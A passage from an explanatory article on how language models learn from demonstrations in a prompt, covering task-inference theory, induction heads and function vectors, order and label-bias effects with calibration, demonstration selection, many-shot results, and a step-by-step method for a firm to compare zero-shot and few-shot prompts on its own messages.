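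The odds that tone rather than topic determines the label start at 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43, and each demonstration multiplies them by four. One demonstration raises them to 1.71, a probability of 1.71 / 2.71 = 0.63. If the next input is a polite question about an invoice, its label should be A if topic determines it and B if tone does, again with a probability of 0.8 in each case. After one demonstration, the probability of B is therefore 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.2 = 0.58.

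| Demonstrations | Probability that the task is tone | Probability that the answer is B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

One demonstration is enough to change the model's answer, and three leave almost no doubt about which task is intended. The model's knowledge of tone and topic stays the same.

Xie and colleagues proved that a model can infer the task from the examples in its prompt in a simplified setting. The model's training documents come from hidden Markov models, which are simple text generators that move between hidden states and write one token at each step. Each task is a different setting of such a generator. A prompt differs from the training documents because its independent examples follow each other abruptly. A real biography, for instance, wouldn't go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof shows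 that the model still identifies the correct task, as long as each example provides more evidence about the task than the abrupt transitions destroy. Longer examples also help, so the texts in the demonstrations are themselves informative.

They also trained small networks on artificial documents of this kind, and the networks learned in context. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It also rose with model size, even between models that predicted the training text equally well, which the theory does not explain.

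The proof requires unlimited demonstrations and a model that has learned its training text perfectly, neither of which is realistic. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) removed both requirements in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They assume that pretraining text is a mixture of tasks, that each task makes up at least some minimum share of it, and that passages on either side of a line break are nearly independent. Under these assumptions, a model that has learned the text approximately comes close to the lowest possible error after a limited number of demonstrations. The number needed grows only moderately (as a polynomial) as the allowed error shrinks or the required certainty rises. They interpret this result to mean that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

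The results with random labels fit this account fairly well. The words in the messages and the names of the classes are evidence about the task even when the messages are paired with the wrong classes, and random errors don't consistently point to a different task. A Stanford AI Lab blog post presents Min and colleagues' experiments as support for the theory.

### A rule that is new to the model

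Bayes' rule multiplies a task's prior probability by the weight of the evidence, so if the prior is zero, the result stays zero however many demonstrations the prompt contains. Both proofs assume that the prior is above zero. Xie and colleagues require the task in the prompt to be one of those that generated the training text, and Wies and colleagues require it to make up at least a minimum share of that text.

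If the firm's staff gave the label A to messages with an even number of words, the sum in the example above would still contain only topic and tone. Some demonstrations would happen to fit the topic rule and others the tone rule, and the model would end up mixing these two wrong rules, however many demonstrations it received.

A defender of the theory can add tasks to the list. One could be "Sort by tone, and call the classes foo and bar", perhaps because pretraining text contains many documents that introduce an arbitrary code and then stick to it. Tasks of this kind would explain the results with foo, bar and digits. Explaining the lists of 16 numbers requires a whole family of formulas, each with its own prior probability. That is possible in principle, but the theory rules out less with each extension. If the list contains every rule that a model could follow, the sum describes anything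 that learns, and recognising a rule is no longer different from learning one.

The theory also suggests that a few demonstrations should usually be enough for a model to identify the task, unless each one provides very little evidence. But GPT-3 did much better at unscrambling words with 100 demonstrations than with one.

### Heads that copy

The theory describes what a good predictor of text would do, but not how a network does it. To find out, researchers have studied attention heads. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers, each containing multiple attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and passes on a mixture of information from them in proportion to those weights. Heads are how information moves from one part of the prompt to another, so whatever a model takes from a demonstration has to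 pass through them.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, a kind of attention head that completes repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head attends to the token after the earlier A and raises the probability of B. If "Mrs Okonkwo" appears near the top of a letter, for example, an induction head would make "Okonkwo" more likely after the next "Mrs". This works even for names that did not appear in the model's training data, because the head copies whatever followed the first occurrence. In small models, two heads in different layers work together to do this.

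Repeating a sequence after seeing it once is a simple kind of few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues argued that the attention heads that do this, called induction heads, are responsible for much of in-context learning in general, in large models as well as small ones. Part of their evidence was that the heads appeared during training at about the point when models got better at using earlier context.

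Literal copying can't fully explain how models use examples, however. If the demonstrations are "Japan: Tokyo" and "France: Paris", the right answer for Egypt is "Cairo", which doesn't appear in the prompt.

### Vectors that carry a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found something in the network that stands for the task as a whole. Their method was as follows:

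1. Run the model on many prompts with correct demonstrations of one task, for example giving the opposite of a word. Record the average output of each attention head at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts where the answers are shuffled among the demonstrations, so that the task is unclear.
3. During one of these shuffled runs, replace the output of a single head with its average from the correct prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer goes up. Repeat this for every head.
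4. Take the few heads with the largest effect across many tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question. The sum is a list of numbers that Todd and colleagues call a function vector.

In GPT-J, ten of the 448 heads were enough. The researchers then gave the model a single word without any demonstrations or instruction, and added the vector to its activations about a third of the way through the layers. They did this for six simple tasks, including plurals, capitals of countries and translation into French:

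| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | One word only | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled demonstrations | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | One word only | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | Shuffled demonstrations | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These percentages count only questions the model had answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so they measure how much of that performance the vector recovers. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. Without it, GPT-J never produced the opposite of x when continuing "When I think of x, I usually", where x stands for a word, but with the vector it did so 61.1% of the time.

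Adding a function vector in the late layers has much less effect than adding it earlier, which suggests that the layers after it, not the vector itself, carry out the task. The vector therefore looks a lot like the outcome of recognition, a compact signal for "opposites" that triggers an ability the model already has. The experiments covered only short, familiar tasks, so they can't show whether a rule as odd as the firm's would also produce a usable vector.

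In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether copying heads or function-vector heads matter more, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every head on both behaviours and took the top 2% for each. In seven of the models, the two groups had no heads in common. They then disabled heads by fixing each one's output at its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each.

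Disabling function-vector heads hurt accuracy far more than disabling induction heads, especially in the larger models. Disabling induction heads also seemed to do some harm at first, but some of those heads scored highly on both behaviours. When Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function-vector heads intact, disabling the induction heads in models with more than a billion weights was no worse than disabling heads at random. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the induction heads still did serious damage.

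They explain the conflict with Olsson and colleagues mostly by a difference in measurement. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is a different ability from answering a question after ten demonstrations. Induction heads matter for that improvement in prediction, and they matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Model size also plays a part in the conflict, since the two kinds of head were about equally important in the model with 70 million weights.

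Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, while none changed in the other direction. In the seven models for which they had snapshots from different stages of pretraining, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that copying helps models develop the more abstract mechanism, but they have not tested this by blocking copying.

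Instructions and demonstrations seem to work partly through different attention heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from short written instructions as well as from demonstrations. The 20 most important heads for instructions and the 20 for demonstrations had only 7 in common in two Llama models with 3 billion weights, and only 4 in two with 8 billion. Min and colleagues had guessed that instructions and demonstrations play largely the same role, but this result suggests that the overlap is not complete. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one. For some models, though, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit may just come from adding a larger vector.

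### Gradient descent inside the prompt

A bolder claim is that a transformer trains a small model on the demonstrations while it reads them. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights step by step to lower the loss. In papers from 2022 and 2023, Akyürek, von Oswald, Dai and their colleagues argued that attention layers can do the equivalent with temporary values, while the network's weights stay fixed.

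The simplest case shows why this is plausible. Let the demonstrations be pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$, and let the small inner model predict $\hat{y} = w x$, with $w$ starting at zero. Its loss is half the sum of the squared errors. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i (x_i\, x)\, y_i$$

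Each demonstration contributes its label $y_i$, weighted by how well its input matches the new one. An attention head does nearly the same thing when it compares the current token with earlier ones and adds up information from them according to the match. The model never has to store the inner weight $w$.

For example, the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule of doubling the input. With a step size of 0.1, one step gives $w$ = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 3 instead of 6. If the layer also subtracts its prediction from each label, leaving 1 and 2, the next layer can take another step, which raises the prediction to 4.5. A third step raises it to 5.25. A deeper network could thus get closer to the rule by taking more steps.

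The mathematics is sound, and the idea has experimental support in simple settings. Jerry Wei and colleagues cite work in which transformers trained from scratch only on problems of this kind matched the standard statistical method for fitting a line. The case is much weaker for large language models. The match is exact only for a simplified form of attention, because ordinary attention first turns its weights into shares that add up to one. Wies and colleagues also point out that a transformer's ability to compute something doesn't show that pretraining on natural text leads it to do so.

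Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with real fine-tuning on ordinary datasets and reported similarities on several measures, but two procedures can have similar effects without being the same. Results with random labels are also hard to reconcile with the idea that in-context learning is a form of fine-tuning. A learner that fits the demonstrations should get worse when the labels are random, but most of Min and colleagues' models hardly did. The larger models that followed flipped labels fit the idea better, though they would also do this if they were using the examples to judge which task was intended.

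So gradient descent may explain how a large model picks up something like the formula behind the lists of 16 numbers, but nobody has shown that it does. That is why Pan and colleagues leave the question open.

### Copying the answers or doing the task

Most of these studies tested finished models or a few snapshots. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models at much closer intervals during pretraining. They used OLMo 3, an open model family whose developers published the training data and many intermediate versions, and confirmed the main pattern on Apertus, another open family.

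Some tests use prompts that contain a shortcut. In one, the demonstrations are correct sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on. The demonstrations are 8 − 7, 1 + 1 and 192 − 189, and the new question is 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence of answers outputs 4, and one that does the subtraction outputs 8. In another test, every demonstration has the same answer, such as 83, but the new question has a different one. A further test is a version of the flipped-label test with 24 to 100 demonstrations.

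The 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 3 got 81% of the sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues found similar jumps in most of their tests, long after the model had become good at ordinary benchmarks. The 7-billion-weight version mostly copied the pattern in the demonstrations. When every demonstration of counting letters had the same answer, its accuracy stayed near 0% throughout pretraining.

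The swings don't look like noise in the testing. Scores on ten common datasets with no shortcut stayed stable over the same period. The behaviour at any one point was also steady, since a single further training step changed almost nothing. Averaging the weights of five successive versions reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suggest that a simple copying mechanism and a more general one compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the latest training data determines which prevails. In a small follow-up, they continued pretraining on data chosen to favour one mechanism, and the model settled on that one. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a related competition during pretraining, between task recognition and task learning. Models with more of this competition did worse at in-context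 learning.

Wen and colleagues mention that the two behaviours might correspond to induction heads and function-vector heads, but they tested only the models' answers, not the heads. Yin and Steinhardt saw function-vector heads strengthen gradually, but they had eight snapshots of each model, too few to catch a collapse and recovery within 40 billion tokens.

These results concern models before instruction tuning, and a user of a finished model gets one fixed version. Which version the developers stop at can still make a difference. After the same further training on mathematics, a version of OLMo 3 that had done well on these tests scored 36.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while a later version that had done badly scored 29.8%.

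The flipped-label test also shows that models can fail to learn the task from the demonstrations in ways other than copying. On long film reviews, the small OLMo models kept calling favorable reviews positive regardless of the labels in the demonstrations, while the large ones often followed the flipped labels. The same version of a model could do well on one collection of reviews and badly on another, and the correlation across versions between performance on two such collections was only 0.43.

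### What "learning" can mean here

Min and colleagues discuss two meanings of "learning". Their models didn't learn in the strict sense of capturing the link between inputs and labels in the demonstrations. They did learn in a broader sense that includes adapting to the kind of text, the possible answers and the format, because their predictions got better. Both uses are defensible, but people who hear that a model "learned from five examples" will usually assume the stricter one.

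The stricter claim is sometimes true of large models. A model that classifies lists of numbers by a formula it has never met, even with 69% accuracy, has learned a new rule from its prompt. A model that follows flipped labels has also learned something new, in a weaker sense, because it already knew the distinction and took only the new names from the prompt. Neither model keeps what it learned, because the weights don't change, and in that respect the process is closer to following written instructions than to being trained.

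The firm can test what its demonstrations do without settling the definition. It can put the cracked-screen example in the prompt with the label "other", then send a few new messages about dented boxes and scratched cases, which the model would normally label "fault". If the model still labels them "fault", it has picked up the format and the familiar task from the prompt but not the firm's rule.

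## When examples help and when they hurt

Shuffling the same demonstrations can change the result of the cracked-screen test. A model's answers also depend on the mix of classes among the demonstrations, how closely they resemble the new message, and where they appear in the prompt. In 2021 these details could decide whether a model did well or no better than guessing. They matter less now, and on some tasks the best prompt for a recent model contains no demonstrations.

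### Order and balance

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label others. They tried every order of the four reviews, for ten different sets. Changing the order alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With two reviews in the prompt, the model got 88.5% right when the negative one came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

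The model tended to repeat whichever label was most common in the prompt, and it favoured the label nearest the end even more strongly. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half were positive. It also favoured words that are common in ordinary text. On a task with 14 equally frequent topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

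These biases help explain why one demonstration can be worse than none. A model given one example often repeats that example's class. On the 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% without demonstrations to 25.9% with one. The firm's four-shot prompt ends with a customer asking about a shop in Leeds, so a model like this one would probably put too many messages in "other".

An order of demonstrations that works well for one model may work poorly for another. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four reviews on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and 51.6% on the next size down. They also ranked the orders by accuracy on each model, and the rankings for GPT-3 with 2.7 billion and 175 billion weights had a correlation of only 0.05. More demonstrations raised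 average accuracy but left a large spread between orders.

The bad orders usually made the model give nearly everything the same label, and Lu and colleagues used this to find better orders without any extra labelled data. They had the model write some reviews of its own, sorted these under each order, and measured how evenly the answers were spread:

$$E = -\sum_k s_k \log s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of the invented reviews that the model put in class $k$. An even split between two classes gives 0.69, and a split of 95% to 5% gives 0.20. Choosing the order with the highest value raised the score of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. The best order scored 86.1%. The largest GPT-3 had less to gain, and choosing the order with a related measure changed its score by about a point or less on 9 of 11 tasks.

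### Correcting for label bias

The biases mostly push the model's probabilities in one direction. Zhao and colleagues show a prompt that made the model rate too many reviews as probably positive, so the usual 50% cut-off caused many errors. A 68% cut-off would have given 94% accuracy. Finding that cut-off normally takes labelled reviews, but they worked out how to estimate it without any.

They put "N/A" in the place of the new review. Since this input has no content, an unbiased model would give each label 50%. With the two demonstrations in their prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. The correction divides the probability of each class by the probability that the class got for the empty input:

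$$q_k = \frac{p_k(\text{new input})}{p_k(\text{N/A})}$$

The class with the largest $q_k$ becomes the answer. With two classes, this is the same as moving the cut-off from 50% to 61.8%.

Suppose the firm's prompt ends with two faults, and a customer writes "Why has my bill gone up since the outage?" The model might give these probabilities:

| Class | Probability for "N/A" | Probability for the message | Message divided by "N/A" |
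|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| Fault | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Cancellation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Other | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.7 |

The model labels the message "fault" without the correction and "billing" with it. It gave "fault" half of its probability before reading any message, so 0.45 is weak evidence for a fault.

The correction helped most where the model was doing badly. In classifying news topics with four demonstrations, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and reduced the spread between different sets of demonstrations from 10.9 points to 1.3. In classifying film reviews with eight demonstrations, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 95.6% to 95.3%. Strings of random letters worked about as well as "N/A" as the placeholder input.

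The method has a few weaknesses. It assumes that all classes should be equally likely for an empty message. If only 2% of the firm's messages are cancellations and the model gives "cancellation" 0.02 for "N/A", the correction multiplies that class's score by 50 and may label some ordinary complaints as cancellations. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that the estimate can also be inaccurate on tasks whose inputs contain several sentences, and describes later methods that try to improve it. The firm also needs the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. Lu and colleagues found that the correction greatly raised average accuracy but left large differences between orders, so label bias only partly explains why order matters.

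### How much order matters on newer models

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how the choice and order of demonstrations affect the scores of 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights and of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. For each task they drew ten sets of demonstrations, put each set in ten orders, and scored every prompt on 500 test questions. Changing only the order gave a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average score) of 2.0 points, and changing only the demonstrations gave 2.3 points. When Zhao and colleagues changed the four film reviews in the prompt of the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3, the standard deviation was about 10 points. The tasks differ, but the instability has clearly shrunk.

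The order of the demonstrations still matters, though. Two orders picked at random typically differ by about two points, which is enough to make a useless change to a prompt look like an improvement. GPT-5 nano was slightly more sensitive to the order of the demonstrations than to which ones it received. Li and colleagues could find a good order by testing 16 to 32 random ones on a separate set of about 250 labelled questions. But the best order for one collection of mathematics problems did no better than an average order on another.

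### Where the demonstrations go

In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) put the same five demonstrations at the start or end of either the system prompt or the user message, and tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on eight tasks. On the four tasks for which they compared averages across models, the start of the system prompt gave the largest gain over zero-shot. The worst place was usually the end of the user message, after the question. Moving the demonstrations there from the start of the message changed more than 30% of the answers on question-answering tasks without improving accuracy.

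Larger models were generally less sensitive to where the demonstrations were placed, but there were exceptions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 did much better on school mathematics problems when the demonstrations came after the question than when they came at the start of the system prompt. The firm's safest starting point is to put the sorted messages before the new one, preferably in the system prompt, and to try another position only if the results are poor.

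### Demonstrations that resemble the input

A firm with a few hundred sorted messages can use a search program to pick the ones most similar to each new message as demonstrations. Gyawali, Caragea and colleagues (2025) compared this method with random choice in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Stance Detection on Financial Targets*. The task was to classify sentences from companies' annual reports and earnings calls as positive, negative or neutral about the company's debt, sales or earnings per share. Similar demonstrations gave better results than random ones for all four models on both kinds of text, by about 2 points on average. The weakest model, Mistral Small 3, improved by about 4 points, and GPT-4.1 mini improved by 1.3.

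The gain is modest, and the setting probably contributed to it. The demonstrations came from earlier documents from the same two companies, and annual reports repeat much of their wording from year to year. Emails in an inbox have fewer close matches. An OpenAI model also wrote the labels, although human reviewers agreed with over 97% of those they checked.

Choosing only by similarity can fill the prompt with near-copies of one message. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, therefore score a whole set of demonstrations at once. A set scores well if its members resemble the new input but not each other. For two demonstrations, their basic formula comes to

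$$\text{score} = r_1^2 \, r_2^2 \, (1 - s^2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the demonstrations' similarities to the new input and $s$ is their similarity to each other. Suppose the new message is about a double charge, and two past messages about double charges have similarities of 0.90 and 0.88 to it and 0.98 to each other. Their score is 0.81 × 0.77 × 0.04 = 0.02. Replacing the less similar one with a message about a refund, with a similarity of 0.70 to the new message and 0.30 to the remaining demonstration, gives 0.81 × 0.49 × 0.91 = 0.36. The refund message wins easily because the second double charge adds almost nothing to the first.

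Similar demonstrations can also sharply reduce accuracy. In some of the settings in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random demonstrations with retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The retrieved demonstrations were problems the model solved only some of the time, so they were hard and had long solutions. The paper attributes the drop to the length of the prompt and to demonstrations, which tend to distract the model from the problem. Even random demonstrations did worse than none in these settings, so the result is more a warning about long reasoning tasks than about sorting messages.

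### Worked solutions to mathematics problems

In 2022, eight worked solutions in the prompt clearly beat an instruction to think step by step. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still holds. They used instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, LLaMA 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and two older models for comparison. The test problems were 1,319 school word problems from GSM8K, each taking a few steps, and 5,000 high-school competition problems from MATH. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

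The worked solutions at first seemed to help on GSM8K, at least partly because of how the standard program scored answers. It ignored the boxed answer and took the last number in the response. If a model boxed 96 and then added that this was the total for 7 months, the program would read the answer as 7. Zero-shot responses often ended in ways the program misread, while the demonstrations all ended with "So the answer is" and a number, which taught the model to finish in a form the program could read. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the questions and solutions in the demonstrations with "xxx" but kept that final phrase, part of the benefit remained. When they replaced the phrase too, the benefit disappeared.

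They then made the program read the number in the box. The corrected zero-shot score was higher than every few-shot score, but the comparison was unfair because the few-shot scores had not yet been corrected. In the next round they used the corrected program for everything and tried seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations, including random choice, similarity to the new problem and a preference for solutions with many steps. Across most models and both tests, the prompts with demonstrations did about as well as zero-shot or worse. Using two, four or six demonstrations instead of eight raised scores on GSM8K by about 0.2 points at best, and on MATH nearly every few-shot prompt scored lower than zero-shot.

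Weak and old models were the exception. LLaMA 3.2 (1 billion parameters), LLaMA 2 (7 billion) and the first Qwen (7 billion) all improved significantly with worked solutions. Slightly stronger small models, such as Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion), did best without them. This largely reconciles the new result with the one from 2022, because the models of 2022 were weak by 2025 standards.

The worked solutions might have been too easy for strong models, so Cheng and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max write better ones. These usually beat the ordinary solutions, and in a few cases they beat zero-shot prompting. For example, six solutions by Qwen2.5-Max helped the largest Qwen2.5 model on MATH. Overall, though, the better solutions gave little or no gain over the much shorter zero-shot prompt.

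Demonstrations can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its score. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without demonstrations and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. The demonstrations fixed 92 answers and spoiled 91. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly ignore demonstrations, because replacing half of the words in them with "XXX" usually did little damage, and because the attention heads in the model they examined gave the demonstrations little weight while it wrote its answer. Given the error counts, "ignore" seems too strong.

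The study covers only mathematics, and only models that are now well behind the best. Stronger models probably gain even less from ordinary worked solutions, since they need less help with the method.

### Reasoning models and facts that reasoning can't supply

Mathematics is unusual because a strong model already knows the method and the problem contains everything else it needs. Other tasks depend on facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as a firm's habit of filing cracked screens under "other".

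The limited evidence on reasoning models fits this distinction. In *TransMode-LLM*, Zhang and Xu (2026) asked models to predict from travel survey data how a person would travel, such as by car, by bus or on foot. Five demonstrations improved the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by up to 42.9%. Adding definitions of the ways to travel and a three-step procedure for deciding improved GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it answers, by 2.3% to 12.5%, but did not reliably help o3-mini or o4-mini.

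A reasoning model can work out its own decision procedure, which would explain why a ready-made one added little. It can't work out how often the people in this survey take the bus, but the demonstrations contain some information about that. Gyawali and colleagues' results on financial sentences are consistent with this. One demonstration per class, with its reasoning written out, raised accuracy on average for every company measure and both kinds of text, and using five or ten per class brought no significant further gain.

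### Zero to eight news items

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, offer a small illustration of how differently models can react to the same demonstrations. They asked five models to sort 200 news items into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The table gives macro-F1 for each number of demonstrations:

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
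| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Llama 3.1 8B gained more from one demonstration than any other model gained from any number of demonstrations. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that it could already tell the topics apart but needed to see the answer format. Llama 3.3 70B had the best zero-shot score of the five models, but its score fell by 0.27 with two demonstrations. Both changes are far too large to be due to chance. The gains for Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini could easily be due to chance, and Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming a gain of 0.04 to 0.05 would take about 700 test items.

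One, two or three demonstrations can't show all four classes, and a model that gets only a world item and a sports item may well become less likely to answer "business". But missing classes can't be the whole explanation, because eight demonstrations are enough to show each class twice, and all three Llama models still scored far below their best with eight. The demonstrations were also grouped by class, so an eight-shot prompt would end with two items from the same class, the arrangement that misled GPT-3 in 2021. With only one dataset and one set of demonstrations, we can't tell whether the losses come from the number of demonstrations, their order or those particular news items. The results don't show that Llama 3.3 70B should never be given demonstrations.

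### Hundreds of demonstrations

Context windows much larger than GPT-3's can hold hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, which makes many-shot prompting possible. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Agarwal and colleagues as finding that the longest prompt may not give the best result, even with hundreds of demonstrations.

On some tasks, accuracy keeps improving well beyond the first few demonstrations. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested image classification, with labelled pictures as demonstrations. On satellite photographs, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy was 38 points higher with many demonstrations than with none, and 31 points higher than with ten. On pictures of skin lesions, it gained 23 points over zero-shot and 16 over seven demonstrations. But on a dataset about drug molecules it gained little, and its best result came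 with 40 demonstrations. These gains are for the best number of demonstrations on each dataset, so a user who has to guess the number would see somewhat smaller ones.

Performance on text tasks with long answers also tends to keep improving as demonstrations are added. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) increased the number of randomly chosen demonstrations from 4 to 128 and found consistent gains on open-ended tasks, perhaps because a long answer contains more to learn from than a one-word label. The results for classification were less consistent. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen2.5-7B was the best of the models with 4 demonstrations and the worst with 128.

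Adding more examples eventually stops helping and can reduce accuracy. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), every model's accuracy rose and then fell as examples were added, dropping sharply beyond 900. A model with 14 billion weights held up better than one with 7 billion. The decline may occur because models often make poor use of material in the middle of a very long prompt.

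A few well-chosen demonstrations can work as well as hundreds. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on six tasks, including elementary mathematics, logical fallacies and fact checking, with 200 questions each.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5% |
| 100, the same for every question | 76.9% |
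| 200, the same for every question | 77.8% |
| 300, the same for every question | 76.9% |
| The 5 most similar out of 100 | 75.8% |
| The 5 most similar out of 300 | 78.3% |

Scores on elementary mathematics improved most, from 54.5% without demonstrations to 66.0% with the five most similar out of 300. Zero-shot was the best method on yes-or-no questions about a passage, at 90.0%. The best method was not significantly better than the next best on any task, so the order of the rows in this table could change if the experiment were repeated. These results suggest that 300 fixed demonstrations have no clear advantage over five similar ones, while adding far more tokens to every request.

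### Choosing between zero and more

These results don't give a number of demonstrations that suits every model and task, so the firm has to compare prompts on its own messages. It could do so as follows:

1. Divide the sorted messages into three groups: one to draw demonstrations from, one for comparing prompts and one for the final test. The comparison group should have at least 250 messages, and the final test several hundred.
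2. Write the best zero-shot prompt possible, with a definition of each class and the exact form of the answer. Read about 50 of the model's raw answers next to the scores to make sure that the scoring program reads them correctly. Without this check, demonstrations may appear to help when they only make the answers easier to read.
3. Look at the errors. If they follow a rule that the instruction left out, such as the one about cracked screens, add the rule in words and score the prompt again.
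4. Try four demonstrations, one for each class, and then eight. Mix the classes so that the prompt doesn't end with several of the same kind, and put the demonstrations before the new message.
5. Repeat each size with at least five different sets of demonstrations in random order. Compare the average macro-F1 with the zero-shot score, and note the spread. A gain of one point means little if the sets differ from each other by three.
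6. If demonstrations help and the firm has a few hundred sorted messages to draw from, try the four or eight most similar to each new message. Go on to hundreds only if the score is still rising at eight.
7. Run the zero-shot prompt and the best alternative once on the final test, and count the messages on which only one of them is right.

Krazius and colleagues used the count from the last step for their significance tests. Suppose the demonstrations correct 12 of the zero-shot prompt's errors and introduce 8 new ones. If the two prompts were equally good, each of these 20 messages would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. The firm should then keep the zero-shot prompt, which is shorter and easier to maintain. If the split is 40 to 20, one at least that uneven would occur by chance only a little more than 1% of the time, and the demonstrations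 are worth keeping. When the firm changes models, it should repeat the comparison from step 2, because demonstrations that helped the old model may hurt the new one.

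## How many labelled examples a prompt replaces

If the firm uses a zero-shot prompt, it no longer needs labelled messages for training. How much work that saves depends on how many labelled messages a trained model would have needed to sort equally well. The GPT-3 results don't give this number, because GPT-3 beat a BERT trained on about 125,000 examples, but the study didn't test a BERT trained on 5,000, which might have scored nearly as well. Finding the number requires training models on progressively more labels until one matches the prompt.

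### Reading the number off a learning curve

*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) measures the value of a prompt in labelled examples. Le Scao and Rush fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with 355 million weights, in two ways. One version had an output layer for classification. The other received a prompt made of the text, a question about it and a blank, and learned to fill the blank with a word such as "yes" or "no". They trained both versions on 10 examples, then on larger sets, up to the full dataset, with four runs at each size, and plotted accuracy against the number of examples.

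The plot has two rising curves. At any given accuracy, the horizontal distance between them is the number of extra labels that the version without a prompt needed to catch up. Le Scao and Rush averaged this distance over the range of accuracies that both versions reached:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{1}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}} \int_{a_{\min}}^{a_{\max}} \bigl(n_{\text{layer}}(a) - n_{\text{prompt}}(a)\bigr)\, da$$

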